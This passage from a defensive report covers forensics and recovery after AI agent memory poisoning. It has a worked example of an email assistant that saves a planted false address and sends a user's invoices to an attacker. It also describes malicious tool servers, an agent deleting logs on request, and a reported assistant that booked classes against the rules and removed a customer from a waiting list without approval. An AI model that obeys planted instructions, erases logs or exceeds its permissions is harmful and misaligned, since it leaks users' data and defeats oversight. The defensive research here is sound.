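| The memory | The current files, and earlier text that the agent read or edited with its tools | Changes that the user or another program made directly |
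| The skills | Often a list of the available skills and their locations | The earlier text of a skill that has since changed |
| The tool call | The tool's name, its arguments and its result | Effects on outside services |
| The identity | Account settings and stored credentials | The permissions the outside service applied, which may be only in that service's log |

OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours when it starts or its logging settings change, so an owner who restarts the agent to see whether the problem goes away may destroy evidence. Session transcripts last longer because OpenClaw renames them instead of erasing them when a user deletes a session.

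Transcripts may also contain the model's reasoning, but the model's provider decides how much of it to release, and some providers release only a summary. Even with every input, an investigator can't be certain why the model acted, because the same input may lead to a different action the next time. The investigator can still establish from the records that a planted note was in memory before the papers went out, which is usually enough reason to remove the note.

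### Why the account log can look normal

Ana's mail provider keeps its own log of her account. For the message sent to the wrong address, that log may show the time, the recipient and the assistant's valid token. Except for the address, the entry looks like those for the assistant's other messages. The mail log has no record of the note that supplied the address, because that note is in the assistant's memory.

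The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a similar problem with an agent that approves purchases. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. Every action carries a trusted identity, which leaves "audit logs that appear legitimate". The Australian agency wrote the guidance with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand, and they released it on 30 April (NSA, 2026).

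An agent's own log can also have too little detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between a log that includes an action and one that has enough detail to reconstruct it. For example, if a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, an investigator would not know whether the query did any harm.

Investigators therefore have to compare several records. Tool calls that Ana's request doesn't explain are suspicious, and so are memory entries created just after the assistant reads a stranger's email. If OpenClaw's runtime log includes a tool call that is missing from the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. A warning from the model can also help, although models sometimes flag planted text but leave it in place.

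An agent that can edit its own logs can erase evidence of a takeover. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an update agent that deletes firewall logs because a malicious employee asks it to and its permissions allow it. They recommend denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs.

Keeping more records for investigators also gives thieves more to steal, because logs can contain passwords and private messages, as the SafeClawArena tests showed. Pustozerova and colleagues note that nobody has yet studied in depth how to balance evidence, storage and privacy.

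They also doubt that the law will settle how long to keep logs. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but amendments have postponed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 or later. Six months may also be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually. The Act doesn't explicitly require logs to cover tool calls or changes to memory, and its duty to report serious incidents depends on whether harm occurs. A company that finds a poisoned memory before it does any damage may have nothing to report.

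### The order of recovery

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to develop and test procedures for containing a compromised agent and recovering from it, but they don't set out the steps. A reasonable order is to stop the harm first and return access last:

1. Stop the agent, along with its scheduled jobs and any helper agents it has started. Don't ask it to explain or repair itself yet, since it may write new entries while doing so.
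2. Copy the evidence before changing anything. This includes transcripts, memory, skills, settings, scheduled jobs and any logs that the harness stores elsewhere. Keep the copies where the agent can't read them.
3. End open sessions and revoke every key and token the agent could use, from a clean device. If a thief may already have copies, do this at the same time as the second step.
4. Inspect memory, settings, skills, scheduled jobs and connected tools together. Any one of them may be able to restore a harmful change that the owner has removed from another.
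5. Check other agents that share the same memory, tools or cloud role, or that have received messages from the compromised agent.
6. Restore a known-good state. Reinstall the software as well if malicious code ran on the machine.
7. Return access gradually, starting with tasks that only read information. Require approval for anything the agent sends or changes until its behaviour has been normal for some time.

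Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* shows why the fourth and fifth steps matter. In its scenario, a dishonest employee connects a malicious tool server to a gateway that several of a company's agents use. The agents discover new tools automatically, so none needs an update. The tool copies conversations to the employee's own storage.

Weeks later the employee leaves and the company revokes their access, but the tool server keeps running. The former employee updates it to plant instructions in the memory of an agent on the company's public website. That agent then encrypts each new sales enquiry with the attacker's key before saving it. Poor memory settings could also let the planted instructions affect other users, because the platform advises keeping users' memories separate but doesn't enforce it.

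This was a security company's demonstration, so no real firm lost its sales records. In a real case, closing the former employee's account would not remove the memory entry or the tool, or recover the encrypted records. The affected company would have to remove both the entry and the tool, because the tool could write the entry again and the entry would stay active without the tool. It would also have to recover the records.

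### Changing the password but keeping the note

Ana's case is simpler because nobody has stolen her password or installed anything. Suppose her assistant reads an email claiming that her accountant has a new address, and saves the claim as fact.

| Date | What happens | What the mail log shows | The planted note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The assistant reads the email | An ordinary message arrives | Saved |
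| 20 March | Ana asks it to send her accountant the quarter's invoices, and it sends them to the attacker | The assistant sends a message with attachments | In use |
| 24 March | The real accountant asks for the invoices, and Ana changes her password | A password change, and the end of all sessions and tokens | Still stored |
| 25 March | Ana reconnects the assistant | A new, valid token | Loaded again |
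| 2 April | Ana asks it to send her tax papers, and it sends them to the attacker | The assistant sends a message with attachments | In use |

Changing the password would have locked out someone who had stolen it, but the attacker never logged in. The assistant was trying to do what Ana had asked, and it used a token she had given it to send the tax papers.

To end the takeover, Ana has to delete the note and search for other places where the assistant has repeated the address, such as a contact list, a summary or a learned skill. The original email is still in her mailbox, and if the assistant reads it again during a search, it could save the same note again. She should therefore move the email somewhere the assistant can't read it and keep a copy as evidence.

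### What rollback loses

Ana could instead restore an earlier copy of the assistant's memory. If she has a backup from every night, the latest clean one is from 2 March, because the assistant saved the note on 3 March. Restoring the backup from 19 March, the day before the first misdirected message, would also bring back the note.

The date that matters is therefore that of the first compromise, which can come long before any visible harm. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) found in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that planted notes could still work after 100 ordinary sessions, or almost three weeks at five sessions a day. If Ana kept only two weeks of backups, her oldest copy on 24 March would be from about 10 March and would already contain the note.

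Going back to 2 March also removes three weeks of legitimate memory. The assistant would lose customers' preferences, decisions about the code and any corrections Ana had made. She could review the newer notes and restore those she trusts, but she might restore the false one too. If she can't tell when the compromise began, she has to choose between an older backup that loses more memory and a newer one that may not be clean.

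Rollback restores what the agent stores but doesn't undo its actions in other systems, so Ana can't take back the invoices it sent. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it. Although nobody had hijacked the assistant, the same limit applies because restoring its memory would not have put the customer back on the list.

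### How well repair works in tests

Few studies have measured recovery, and those mostly cover memory. The most detailed, *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, July 2026), uses 310 cases from office work, daily life, and coding and science. In each case an agent first encounters malicious content. If the content reaches memory, one copy of the agent does a later task that the content might affect, and another copy tries to repair the memory. The repair request is the same in every case and doesn't specify which entry is false.

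The tests covered 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they did this while keeping every necessary good memory in only 56.1%. In about 30% of poisoned cases, they got rid of the attacker's text but also damaged memories that the user needed.

The harness made a large difference to the share of poisoned cases that GPT-5.5 repaired without losing good memories, which the table shows. "Native" is the memory that comes with the harness, and the other three are separate memory systems.

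| Memory system | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 87.5% | 51.2% |
| Mem0 | 86.0% | 62.0% |
| Mem0-Graph | 86.7% | 35.0% |
| A-MEM | 93.3% | 24.0% |

A-MEM had the best result on OpenClaw and the worst on Hermes, so the memory system alone doesn't determine how well an agent recovers. A high repair rate also doesn't mean an agent resists attacks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on OpenClaw, switching from native memory to A-MEM raised the repair rate from 46.3% to 87.6% but lowered the rate of completed attacks only from 59.0% to 56.5%.

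Chen, Xie and colleagues ran each case once per combination. A language model judged most of the results and agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time, so small differences between systems may mean little. Losing a single necessary memory also counts as a failure, which is a stricter standard than some owners would apply.

Repair is easier when someone already knows which memory entry is harmful. In *MemPoison* (2026), researchers deleted the known planted entry, searched the memory again and reran the task. At three difficulty levels, this restored clean behaviour in over 90% of cases where the agent had originally followed the entry. This suggests that finding the entry is harder than removing it, at least when the agent hasn't copied it elsewhere.

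*memorywire* (2026) reports a test of automatic recovery methods on a memory with 30 planted entries. It scores each method from 0 to 1:

score = harmonic mean of (share of planted entries removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to the entries coming back

A method that removes 90% of the planted entries and keeps 60% of the useful memory, with none of the planted entries returning, would score 0.72. Doing nothing or erasing everything scores zero. Methods based on recorded origins and rollback worked best. A content scanner scored only 0.036 because it checked for signs of injection and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were plausible false facts.

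No automatic method could remove an instruction embedded in a true entry from a trusted source while keeping the rest of the memory. Deleting the entry would also delete the true fact, so *memorywire*'s tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. This result favours the paper's own proposal, a format that records where entries come from, but the scanner's failure is consistent with how hard it is to recognise false facts from their wording.

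Some memory systems mark an old entry as invalid instead of deleting it, which preserves the history for investigators. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether the mark stops an agent from using the entry. The study gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement, such as a rule that let one reviewer approve a software release and a newer rule that forbade this.

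Two of the systems returned the old policy they had marked invalid and ranked it above the new one. One did so by default and the other only with a changed setting. Across nine models, agents then took the forbidden action in 43.1% of trials. Telling them to ignore outdated facts lowered this only to 37.2%, since nothing in the text they received showed which policy was outdated. When invalid entries were filtered out before the model saw them, agents never took the forbidden action in 1,620 trials.

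Most of these entries were outdated company rules, not an attacker's text, but the same lesson applies to the planted note. Ana should keep a copy for the investigation and delete the original from the live memory, or at least check that an ordinary question no longer retrieves it.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (October 2026) describes a method that gradually weakens suspicious memories while strengthening good ones. Groups of agents using it completed 92.96% of their tasks while under attack. That figure measures useful work, so it doesn't show that the planted content was gone.

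Nobody seems to have measured a full recovery, from stopping the agent to returning its access. The published figures don't cover how long recovery takes, how often investigators miss an altered skill or scheduled job, or how often an attacker regains control through a connected agent. Baek and colleagues found that studies often record an agent's state incompletely, which would also make such a recovery hard to reproduce.

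### Official advice and measures that make recovery easier

An owner can make most of these steps easier before anything goes wrong. The simplest improvement is to have the harness record each memory entry's origin, including the session, time and source. Ana could then find and delete every entry that came from the malicious email without losing three weeks of other notes. The harness has to record the origin itself, because the attacker's text could influence anything the model writes. It also needs to keep the origin when the agent merges or summarises entries, or Ana won't be able to trace the new entries back to the email.

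If changes to the agent's memory required Ana's approval, she would have a chance to stop the note on 3 March. The request should show the proposed entry and its source, so that she sees that her accountant's new address comes from a stranger's email. She may stop reading requests carefully if she gets dozens a day, so it would be more practical to ask only about entries that come from outside content or that affect payments, contacts or permissions. A record of approvals also helps to date the first compromise.

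The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when a job is complete and cover only the resources the job needs. A stolen credential then soon stops working, and an investigator has fewer systems to check. AWS's narrower default role has a similar benefit.

They also recommend using separate agents to read, coordinate and act. If the agent that reads Ana's email can't send messages or change long-term memory, an injection has fewer places to persist. Each agent should have its own identity, so that logs show which one acted. The separation only helps if the agents don't pass instructions along unchecked.

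Skills and settings need version histories. If Ana's team stores each approved version of its release procedure, an investigator can compare the installed copy with it, see when it changed and restore the approved version. The agencies similarly advise restricting tools to an approved list of specific versions that are checked regularly. Such a list would have helped in the Zenity scenario, in which the attacker updated a tool that the company's agents already trusted.

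When an agent returns to service, their guidance recommends increasing its access and independence in stages, and reducing them again after failures. It also recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is more cautious than much current practice. This would probably rule out an assistant with access to Ana's whole mailbox and her company's code.

The guidance lists good practices but includes no tests of how much each one helps. It calls for a way to return to known-good behaviour but gives no procedure for cleaning a poisoned memory.

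### Four defences in Trojan Hippo Bench

Das and colleagues tested some memory defences. In their May 2026 benchmark, a simulated email assistant reads one malicious email and may save its instructions. The instructions stay unused until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as health or tax. An attack succeeds if the assistant then sends all the personal details in the user's message to the attacker. A program kept adapting the emails to each memory system and defence.

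The four defences act at different points:

- Storing only user messages keeps the assistant's replies, which may repeat text from an email, out of memory.
- Blocking writes after untrusted reading means that the assistant saves nothing more in a session once it has opened the inbox.
- Limiting each entry to 80 characters makes it harder to store a complete set of instructions.
- Tracking untrusted content labels everything the assistant saves after reading the inbox. If a later session loads a labelled entry, the software blocks all outgoing messages in that session.

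Each cell gives the attack success rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 ordinary sessions, then the average success rate on seven kinds of useful work when there was no attack. Two defences didn't apply to every memory system.

| Defence | List of saved facts | Mem0 | Searchable history | Rolling history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85%, 74% | 80%, 94% | 85%, 99% | 100%, 86% |
| Store only user messages | Not applicable | 10%, 76% | 5%, 89% | 5%, 75% |
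| Block writes after untrusted reading | 0%, 54% | 5%, 66% | 5%, 71% | 0%, 57% |
| Limit entry length | 85%, 59% | 20%, 79% | 30%, 89% | Not applicable |
| Track untrusted content | 0%, 51% | 0%, 65% | 0%, 71% | 0%, 57% |

With a searchable history, blocking writes and tracking untrusted content both average 71%, but they fail at different work. In each case, the assistant did five kinds of work well and two not at all. Blocking writes prevented it from remembering anything it had learned in a session where it read the inbox. Tracking untrusted content prevented it from sending a reply after reading email, which is most of what some people want from an email assistant.

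Storing only user messages instead made the assistant unreliable at recalling its own earlier suggestions. With a searchable history, success on tasks that required this fell from 95% to 25%. Das and colleagues conclude that the best choice depends on the user. Blocking writes worked best for someone who mainly wants an assistant to remember things, while storing only user messages worked best for someone who mainly wants help with email.

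Limiting the length of entries was the weakest defence because attackers could write shorter instructions. The limit had no effect on Gemini when the assistant kept a list of saved facts.

Tracking untrusted content is the only one of the four with a proof. Planted instructions can't take effect unless the assistant loads them, and loading them blocks outgoing messages. The proof assumes that the labels follow the content everywhere, so it doesn't cover an assistant that copies untrusted text into an unlabelled entry. It also covers only sending data out, so a false fact could still mislead Ana in an answer on her screen.

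Other results are less certain than they look in the table. Each attack success rate comes from only 60 runs, and rates varied widely when the researchers changed the order of the ordinary sessions, so a difference between 0% and 5% is not a good reason to prefer one defence over another. GPT-5-mini, the other main model in the tests, had lower rates with most defences, but both models are now well behind the leading ones.

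The benchmark turns each defence on before the malicious email arrives. Someone who adopts a defence after a takeover still has the old memory, whose notes have no labels. Ana would have to treat all of those notes as untrusted until she had reviewed them, and the strictest defence would stop her assistant from sending email whenever it used one.
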